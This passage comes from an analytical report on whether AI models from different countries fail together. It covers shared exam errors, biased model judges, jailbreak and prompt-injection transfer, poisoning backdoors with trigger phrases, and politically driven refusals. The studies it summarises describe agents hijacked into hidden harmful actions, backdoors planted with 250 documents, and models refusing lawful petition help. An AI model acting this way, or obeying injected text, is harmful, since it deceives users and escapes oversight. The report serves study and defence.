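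Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, and chance-adjusted measures correct for this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A chance-adjusted score counts only the agreement above that level, usually as a share of the largest possible excess, so models that match on 91% of questions would score 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) presents a finer version. According to Kim and colleagues, it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option as well as their final choices.

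With two models, ρ and the error rates determine the all-wrong rate (β) exactly. Chen's proof shows that they do not with three or more. In both cases below, each of three models is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and any two are both wrong on 8, so ρ is 0.25 for every pair.

| Number of questions out of 100 | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No model is wrong | 64 | 56 |
| Exactly one model is wrong | 12 | 36 |
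| Exactly two models are wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three models are wrong (β) | 0 | 8 |

In case A, at least one model is right on every question, but two of the three are wrong on 24 questions, so a majority vote could do worse than a single model. In case B, all three models are wrong on 8 questions, and at least two are right on the rest. Case A is better if the only concern is every model failing at once, while case B is better for someone who plans to follow the majority.

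### What the large comparisons found

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that publish each model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. Two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time there, compared with 33% for random choices. Every pair on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choices would.

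Shared origins explained only a little of the agreement between models. On the Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and a shared company by 6.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by about 13.5 points on HELM, even if different companies made them, and by about 5 points on the Hugging Face data. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, national programmes that catch up with the leading laboratories could make mistakes more like theirs.

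In the HELM data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, by the American company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two. Overlap this close is a reason to check whether two models were built from the same earlier model. A government could make the comparison even if a supplier refuses to release weights or training logs, because it needs only the models' answers.

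Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, where the equivalent of β is the share of applicants whom every employer rejects. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Not all of that gap comes from different models making the same mistakes, since good judges should all reject an unsuitable applicant and some firms would have drawn the same model.

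Chen's preprint, from the company Kaikaku, compares β, the share of questions that every model fails, with a prediction based on data about pairs of models. It covers 67 models from 21 providers, including the main American and Chinese developers. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on each question and fails when the score drops below a threshold. It also assumes that the scores follow a joint bell curve and are correlated across models as strongly as the pairwise data imply. For a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, this predicts that all 67 models will fail on 2.1% of them, or 2.3% if each pair has its own correlation. In fact, all 67 failed on 5.2% (17 problems).

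With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The size of the excess also depends on the prediction method. The correlation between hidden scores (0.78) is higher than the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers (0.53). An earlier version of Chen's analysis used 0.53, which predicts a β of only 0.16%, so the observed rate was more than thirty times the prediction. Chen attributes the remaining excess to problems that every model fails for a common reason. In a smaller pool of 15 models, observed β still exceeded the prediction when Chen kept only one model from each provider.

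β is also unusually sensitive to mistakes in the test itself, because a wrong answer key makes every model look wrong at once. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from American, Chinese and Canadian developers and inspected the five that every model missed. One referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models preferred something more specific. Only those last two clearly reflect a weakness in the models. If Chen's 17 mathematics problems include a few with similar defects, the gap between observation and prediction would shrink.

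A group of models with a low β is useful only if someone knows which one to believe. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The vote did badly because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In Chen's 15-model pool, four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question gained almost nothing over always using the best model. One method used a language model to pick the expert, and that language model picked the same one every time.

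### Models that grade other models

Developers now often use one model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested how correlated errors affect these grades. They used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, which marked an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own answer. Every judge overrated models weaker than itself, often by more if they came from its own provider. The judges underrated models stronger than themselves.

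Shared errors can make a judge too lenient towards the model it grades. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10 of 100 four-option questions, and the model it grades is wrong on 30. If their errors were independent, the judge would give the weaker model about 64 marks instead of 70, mainly because it would reject right answers to questions that it got wrong itself. If both are wrong on the same 8 questions, and give the same wrong answer to 5 of them, the weaker model gets 73. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that resemble them.

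*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that this kind of failure looks like success to whoever oversees the system, because several models check the work and all agree. It recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

A ministry that uses the best foreign model to compare its candidates can run into both distortions. It will probably overrate a weak candidate that shares the judge's mistakes, and it may underrate a national model on the subjects the country built it to handle. A Swiss model that states a cantonal rule correctly will lose marks if the judge has the rule wrong. Apertus's developers took a similar risk when they used a Qwen model to score answers for training. Kim and colleagues suggest checking each pairing of judge and model against answers that people have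 verified.

### Whether models from different countries make different errors

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of a developer's country. Kim and colleagues estimated the effects of company, architecture, size and accuracy, and Chen grouped models by provider. Some of the published numbers still limit how large the effect of country could be.

Chen's 15-model pool has ten American models, four Chinese and one French. Of the 96 pairs of models from different providers, 54 are also from different countries. On a mix of easier questions, ρ averaged 0.53 for pairs from the same provider and 0.46 for pairs from different providers. If models from rival companies in one country were as alike as models from a single company, which is probably an exaggeration, the 54 cross-border pairs would have to average about 0.41 to produce the 0.46 average. On a harder set of questions, the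 same calculation gives about 0.36 across borders, compared with 0.40 within one provider. On this evidence, pairing models from different countries lowers ρ by at most a quarter, and perhaps by much less. This estimate comes from one pool of models and a few hundred questions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested substitution directly, using pairs of AI agents in which one agent hands its work to the other. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for one agent significantly reduced the correlation. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that choosing a model from a different vendor would reduce it further, but they found no such effect. This is consistent with the small effect of company in the exam data, although the experiment did not compare countries.

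The most direct comparison by country concerns Chinese slang. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CIBuzzBench*, asked three American and three Chinese models to match each of 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords to an English expression. The three wrong options were a literal translation, an expression on a related topic, and a near miss with a similar purpose but a different meaning. For example, "4000+" is a coded curse that wishes death on someone's family. The literal option was "four thousand plus", and the near miss was "curse word".

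The American and Chinese models tended to make different kinds of error. The most common errors from the American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were near misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max more often chose literal translations, as did the third Chinese model, GLM-5.2, when its instructions were in English. Chinese instructions reduced the share of literal errors across all six models, and GLM-5.2's errors then looked less like those of the other Chinese models. But answers to individual questions did not divide by country. On "4000+", Gemini, Qwen and GLM were right, while GPT and DeepSeek chose the literal answer.

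Wang and colleagues report each model's mix of errors but not how often two models missed the same buzzword, so ρ between countries cannot be calculated from their study. GPT-5.5 also drafted the options, though people checked them. If a model's national origin affects its errors anywhere, it should do so on slang, but American models scored best even there. A difference on slang may not carry over to engineering or medicine, where models from both countries learn largely from the same international literature.

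Manrique and colleagues go further and infer that capability matters more than training lineage, but their data only partly support this. They grouped models by how often the models gave the same answer on Colombian law. GLM 5.2 fell into a tight cluster with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, while models from one provider did not always pair up. But the measure counts right answers as well as wrong ones, so strong models would cluster together even if their errors had nothing in common. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5.2 were each right on about 86% of questions, so they had to agree on at least 72%. The two weakest models, right on about 58%, had to agree on only 16%.

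A better test would compare pairs of models that are equally accurate and share no known ancestor, with the pairs differing only in whether the two developers work in the same country. It would also need questions in several languages, since contest problems like those Nogueira and colleagues used look much the same everywhere.

### The objection that hard questions explain the correlation

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that a figure for correlated errors has no fixed meaning, because it depends on what the analyst thinks independent models would have done. Garg and Raghavan both helped establish the subject. Garg worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan co-wrote the first formal paper on algorithmic monoculture.

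Jo and colleagues object to the usual baseline, which considers only how accurate each model is and ignores the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They then predicted each answer from these estimates and counted as correlation only the overlap these predictions didn't explain. When they applied this method to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, the correlations shrank sharply, and some fell from strongly positive to slightly negative.

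This correction can also hide real similarity, because a group of very similar models disagrees too little to reveal it. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models of three types to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and share characteristic weaknesses. When the researchers analysed only the forests, the forests' errors looked almost independent, because the method classed the questions that forests get wrong as difficult. When the researchers added other types of model that got those questions right, the similarity became visible. OpenAI's models showed the same pattern on HELM.

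No general rule settles which baseline is right. Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of joint errors. They recommend choosing several defensible baselines in advance, trusting only conclusions that hold under all of them, and looking for an interpretable reason where the results differ. When they allowed two kinds of ability instead of one on the Hugging Face data, the models split into two groups. These groups did not correspond to skill in particular subjects but more closely matched the models' contributors, families and development pipelines, so some of the correlation does come from shared origins. On HELM, which covers mainly commercial models, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all too similar for the method to work.

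The objection matters less for national models than it first seems, because a country suffers the same harm whether its models fail together because of a shared flaw or because the problem was hard for all of them. The distinction does matter in deciding what to do, since separate training can remove errors that come from a shared base model or data set, but not errors on questions that defeat every model built by current methods. If Jo and colleagues are right that difficulty accounts for most of the overlap, national programmes have less to gain from building separately than the original correlations suggested.

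"Difficulty" here also means difficulty for the models in the sample. A question that all language models fail may be easy for a person, a database or an older kind of program. A government that wants a second opinion from a source that makes different mistakes might do better to consult one of these than to commission another language model.

### What exam errors can and cannot show about catastrophes

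Multiple-choice exams probably overstate some kinds of similarity between models. Question writers make the wrong options tempting, so two models that do not know the answer will often choose the same one. Outside an exam there is no list of options, and the two models might recommend quite different things.

The multiple-choice format can also hide joint failures, because models sometimes guess the right answer. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, β rose to 12.7%. On programming tasks, where answers were checked by running the code, β was 7.9%.

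Exams also don't usually ask about events that happened after training ended. In the Colombian study, one of the questions that nearly every model missed depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. The models had no internet access, whereas a deployed system could look up the ruling. But in a fast-moving crisis there may be little reliable material to look up, and models from different countries trained on text from similar years would all lack information about it.

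Forecasting is closer to the judgements a government might need. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events that had since been resolved on the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. The meaning of that number again depends on the baseline, because some correlation is unavoidable when the future is uncertain. If two forecasters both give a 60% chance to each of a hundred events, and sixty happen, their errors are identical every time, although neither made a mistake.

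All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the combined forecasts of Metaculus's users were much more accurate. Governments that asked several such models whether a rival's military exercise would turn into an attack could get the same exaggerated warning from each. But all three models come from American companies, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the study doesn't show whether a Chinese or French model would provide independent forecasts.

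Exam studies are also limited to frequent mistakes, which models make on anything from a few per cent to half of all questions. A catastrophe would probably come from a rare mistake in unusual conditions, where Butler and Finelli's warning about life-critical software applies. The share of ordinary errors that two models have in common may not show whether they would both make that rare mistake.

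A wrong answer also does harm only if somebody acts on it. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care, and all nine were wrong on 42.1% of them. This β is far above Chen's, but the scoring was strict. For the 419 questions from published case reports, the only answer counted as right was what the treating doctor had done, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases. For the 1,586 questions from treatment guidelines, where the standard is clearer, β was 35.7%.

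The nine models shared many knowledge gaps but responded to them differently. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro unsafely committed to a treatment three to five times as often as the other seven, for example when they should have asked for missing information. They did not score higher overall. A test of knowledge would miss this difference in behavior, which could lead one hospital to give the wrong drug and another to order a test when their models have the same gap.

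## Attacks that work on many models at once

Exam errors depend on which questions come up, but an attacker can search for an input that defeats one model and then try it on every other model they can reach. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model gives help that its safety training should have prevented. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that someone else's AI agent reads and follows. Attackers can also exploit flaws in the software that runs a model, regardless of the model's weights.

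Attack transfer matters most for models that outsiders can't test. A ministry may keep its model private, but an attacker who expects attacks to transfer can develop one on a downloadable model and use it against the ministry's without testing it there first.

### Why attacks transfer

In 2023 Andy Zou and others developed jailbreaks on open-weight models that also worked on closed ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). Developers have since replaced those models, but the result led researchers to ask why models from different companies would share a weakness.

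One explanation for why attacks work on many models is that the models learn from similar data. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises research on image classifiers, which found that different models tend to learn the same fragile patterns. These patterns help a model answer correctly in ordinary use, but a small, well-chosen change to the input disrupts them. Language models trained on much the same web pages could plausibly share fragile patterns too.

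A second explanation is that models come to represent text internally in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models by Meta, Google and Alibaba. To measure similarity, they listed, for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and compared these lists between models. They also checked how well an attack's strength against one model predicted its success against another. The prediction was never poor for two highly similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so this kind of similarity can't be the only cause.

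Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by having one company's model (the teacher) answer 52,000 harmless instructions and training another company's model (the student) on the answers. Each of the three pairs had one American and one Chinese model. In the pair that changed most, the two models' lists of 100 nearest prompts shared about 59 entries, up from about 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred better to the teacher after this training. Distillation between countries could therefore give attackers a better stand-in for a closed model, even if the distilled answers are harmless.

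The third candidate is similar safety training. Most developers use similar methods to train models to obey instructions and refuse certain requests. An attack that exploits a general weakness in how models determine whose instructions to follow could therefore work on many of them. The best evidence for this comes from public contests.

### Transfer between models on one base

Jailbreaks are more likely to transfer between models that share a base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned from a public model were more vulnerable to jailbreaks developed on that model than to jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. Gupta and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in 16 models that accept both text and pictures. Text jailbreaks succeeded between 0 and 100% of the time on models they were not made for, and they tended to succeed more often when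 the two models contained the same language model.

Anyone who downloads Qwen can prepare attacks on national models adapted from it, including ones not yet in service. Keeping the fine-tuning data private protects against such attacks less than a ministry might hope.

### What public contests found

In public red-teaming contests, organisers pay outsiders to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attacks that worked on one model usually worked on others. One attack succeeded 58%, 50% and 45% of the time on three of Google's models.

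*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that gives a clearer view of transfer between countries. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

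The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. These are some of the results:

| Model attacked | Developer's country | Share of attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | China | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | China | 35% |
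| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | US | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | China | 53% |

American models are both at the top of the table and near the bottom, so a developer's country is a poor predictor of how well its model resists other people's attacks.

Between American developers, how often an attack carried over depended on which model it had first beaten. Attacks that had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, or xAI's Grok 4, worked on Opus 4.5 1–5% of the time. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other twelve contest models, including OpenAI's and xAI's, 44–81% of the time, so on average such an attack would defeat at least five of them.

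Transfer between American and Chinese models was just as lopsided. At least 44% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on each Chinese model. None of the attacks that beat Qwen worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25–64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. The researchers published 95 attacks that beat Qwen but no closed model. Even if Alibaba distilled American models, as US agencies allege, this did not make Qwen a useful stand-in for Claude for developing attacks.

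CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's centre for testing AI, describes the same pattern, in which attacks that work on robust models also work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which gets past strong safety training must exploit something basic in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model will tend to beat weaker ones too, even if Claude and Qwen have nothing special in common.

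Some weaknesses seem to be general. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues see this as a sign that the flaw comes from something common to the developers' training. They add that participants may also have known the same tricks beforehand.

The contest probably overstates somewhat how well attacks transfer between models. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, and they saw the agent's whole task history, which a real attacker seldom would. The sample of 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 is also small, which makes the result less certain. But successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model, so a 44% success rate on another developer's model looks high by comparison.

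A model's robustness therefore matters more to a government than how much it differs from other models. A model as resistant as the best ones would be largely safe from attacks developed on weaker models, while a weak model would be exposed to attacks developed on almost any other model. The contest included no weak model that was safe because it was unusual.

### Where transfer fails

Attacks that work on one model often fail on others. Angell and colleagues call transfer between models inconsistent and hard to predict, especially against heavily safety-trained models. In 2024, two research groups separately found that images designed to jailbreak one model did not work on others.

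Gupta and colleagues explain the failure with pictures by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and calculates its output as w·φ(x), a weighted sum of them. A second network uses the rotated list Q⁻¹φ(x), with weights rotated to match, so it gives the same output for every input. The two kinds of attack then have different effects:

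- An attack that changes x harms both networks equally, because they respond identically to every input.
- An attack that adds δ to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most harmful change of its size, the second effect is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as the first.

With H = 4,096, a common size for a small language model, the harm to the second network is about 1.2% of the harm to the first, and the change is as likely to push the second network's output in the opposite direction as in the same one.

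The experiments mostly agree with this. Ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights shared weaknesses to altered pictures, but rarely to altered internal representations. Attacks on the internal representations of language models also failed to transfer, except between models whose representations were already closely aligned. Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures affect a language model more like changes to its internal representations than like text.

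If so, the picture encoder that Naver borrowed from Alibaba was less dangerous than it seemed. A picture that jailbreaks Alibaba's model might not jailbreak Naver's, because the layers after the encoder differ. But an outsider who wants to hijack a ministry's agent would normally do it with text in a document, and text attacks do transfer between models.

### Poisoned web pages

An attacker can also act before a model exists by planting text that developers will later train on. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text this takes. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make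 a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

In one data-poisoning experiment, 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, though 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make big models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger corpus doesn't protect a model, and it gives the attacker more places to plant them.

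National teams that pre-train from scratch may all be exposed to the same poisoned pages. Once a page enters Common Crawl, any team that uses that snapshot may train on it, and the attacker does not need to know which countries those teams work for. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which many developers also use. The main safeguard is that teams filter differently, so Apertus's strict quality filters may have removed a poisoned page that another country's team kept.

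A backdoor would also escape the tests researchers use to measure correlated errors. Five national models with the same backdoor could make quite different mistakes on exams, but all five would fail together once somebody used the trigger phrase.

The study leaves open how serious the threat is. Making a model produce gibberish is a crude attack, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted text could teach an AI agent to commit sabotage in particular circumstances. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading ones, and Apertus's first training stage alone used about 33 times as much text.

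Further training on clean text does seem to weaken backdoors. The team gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, and then kept training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how the team had inserted it. A country that continues pre-training a foreign base model for a long time may therefore weaken a hidden backdoor as a side effect, while one that only post-trains the model has less reason to expect this.

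In fine-tuning too, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so two countries' models could end up with the same backdoor if their developers use the same contractor.

Propaganda can reach many models by the same route without any trigger phrase. A government that publishes one false claim on hundreds of websites adds to the text that other countries' models learn from, as Chinese state media already do, according to the study by Waight and colleagues. The figure of 250 documents does not apply here, because a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, whereas a false claim about a well-known event has to outweigh all the accurate reports. Propaganda should work best on obscure subjects and in languages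 with little text online, where a few hundred pages could be most of the relevant training text. Several national models could then repeat the same false claim about, say, a border incident that few reporters covered.

### Weaknesses that other countries' models lack

Some models are easier to attack than others. CAISI reports that in its tests, DeepSeek's models were easier than leading American models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away passwords. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the contest results partly support it. Attackers succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it was tested in, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37. They also succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, so the weakness is not specific to Chinese models.

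National adaptation can create new weaknesses. Chae and colleagues put ten harmful requests to nine models, first plainly and then in 75 disguised versions each.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | US | 1 of 10 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | US | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thailand | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
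| Exaone3-7.8B | South Korea | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | France | 2 of 10 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 0 of 10 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Sweden | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | France | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |

The Thai and Swedish models are both based on Llama3-8B. The Thai model gave harmful answers to disguised requests about twice as often as Llama3-8B, and the Swedish model did so four and a half times as often. Chae and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning for local use without rigorous safety work, an explanation that agrees with earlier research. The Swedish model also answered half of the undisguised harmful requests, so much of its high rate reflects a general failure to refuse rather than a special weakness to jailbreaks.

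The test used one attack method and only ten requests, and all the models are now old. Chae and colleagues also did not report which disguised requests beat which models, so their figures can't show how many of Llama's weaknesses its Thai and Swedish descendants inherited. But the results show that two countries can adapt the same American model and get very different levels of protection.

An attack that exploits a gap in the Swedish model's safety training may fail on the Thai model, which limits the damage if a catastrophe requires several countries' systems to fail at once. Diversity doesn't help against someone who needs only one weak model, and if that model can be downloaded, people in every country can exploit its weakness.

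## Whether national post-training is a thin layer over a shared base

The Thai and Swedish teams adapted the same American model, but their versions differed greatly in their protection against jailbreaks, so adaptation changes something. People disagree about how much. Some think post-training mainly sets an assistant's manner and which requests it refuses, while its values and habits of judgement come from pre-training. National models built on one base would then differ in ordinary use but behave alike in a crisis that their post-training didn't cover. Others think post-training can change a model's dispositions so thoroughly that two countries could make models of quite different character from the same weights. The dispute over homogeneous takeoff depends on the same question.

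### Moral surveys find little difference between countries

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that people in both countries had already answered. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and authority. The other survey was 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how justifiable actions such as divorce or terrorism are. They gave each model each survey 20 times, adjusted for any general tendency to give high or low ratings, and used cosine similarity to compare the pattern of answers with each person's.

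The models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, wherever their developers were based. On the World Values Survey questions, their average similarity was 0.30 higher to American participants than to Chinese ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. When the researchers also varied the language of the questions and told some models that they were Chinese or American, a very small effect of origin appeared on both surveys. On the World Values Survey, language and assigned nationality each had about five times as much effect as origin, but neither came close to eliminating the gap.

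A few subjects account for most of the tilt. The models and the American participants rated statements about care much higher than the Chinese participants did. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, although Chinese rules require models to embody socialist values.

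The surveys are crude measures. Five of the 20 models refused some World Values Survey questions, such as the one on abortion, so the main comparison on that survey covers only 15. The moral questionnaire separates the two populations poorly, because the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Even so, every model leaned further towards the Americans than that average did. A model's rating of how justifiable an action is also doesn't show what the model would do if it controlled a payment system.

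Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes: the large share of English text on the web, distillation from American models, and training for harmlessness, which may favour the concern for care that Americans express. They can't test these because developers don't publish their data. If English web text is the cause, a national team would have to change its pre-training to get different values, but if harmlessness training is the cause, post-training makes the models alike, and the team could do it differently.

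Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, also found that a model's origin did not predict how well it matched its own country's culture. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, along with an image generator from each company, on eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology. In one, the model chooses which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair things by relationship (seagull and sky) and Americans by category (seagull and dog), but GPT-4o paired by relationship more often than ERNIE did. In another task, ERNIE, prompted in English, gave calm, pleasant feelings the highest possible rating in every run. Hu and colleagues think training on human feedback gave it the persona of a relentlessly positive assistant, though they did not test this.

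GPT-4o and ERNIE behaved differently on most of these tasks, but their differences did not match those between American and Chinese people. This mismatch matters for anyone who wants a model to express a national culture. It matters less for correlated failure, which depends on whether models differ at all. The study included only one company from each country, so it can't show whether the differences come from the country or the company.

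### Political questions find a great deal

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, then had each model judge from its own description how favourably the writer regarded the person. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it overstates the effect of the developer alone, but separate comparisons by language and by region both found differences. Developers have since replaced these 2024 models.

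Models tend to cluster together on tests that place them on a left-right scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) summarises several such tests, including one in which 96.3% of models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. The two sets of results are compatible, because models can agree about taxes and divorce and still disagree about Hong Kong.

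The sharpest national differences are in what models refuse to discuss. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, though the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS, reports that the Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Western models.

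A high refusal rate could simply mean that a model is cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated caution from politics by changing only the place. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented country. Apart from the city names and the word for the government, the wording was identical. These are the shares the models refused in English:

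| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed users to official channels when the city was Chinese. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Scholars have long described Chinese censorship as targeting organising more than expression.

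The contrast between countries is much less certain for harmful requests in general. Relative to other harmful requests, Chinese models refused political requests 18.4 percentage points more often than American models did. But when Liu and colleagues reassigned the country labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments gave a gap at least as large. The gap disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so sensitivity about China is not unique to Chinese developers.

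Other results from the same study favour the thin-layer view. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models, in Chinese, to classify such requests, the three models that never declined the task labelled 95.2% of them correctly as not organising anyone. The models could evidently draw this distinction, even though they didn't apply it when refusing. Counting only refusals also misses some of the control, because 23% of the models' political answers in Chinese deflected the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English.

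A national model inherits these refusals if the original developer trained them into the weights it builds on, but not if they come from a filter on the developer's own servers. A Japanese or Saudi team that starts from Chinese weights could therefore acquire Chinese taboos along with the model's knowledge.

### Which stage of training creates the differences

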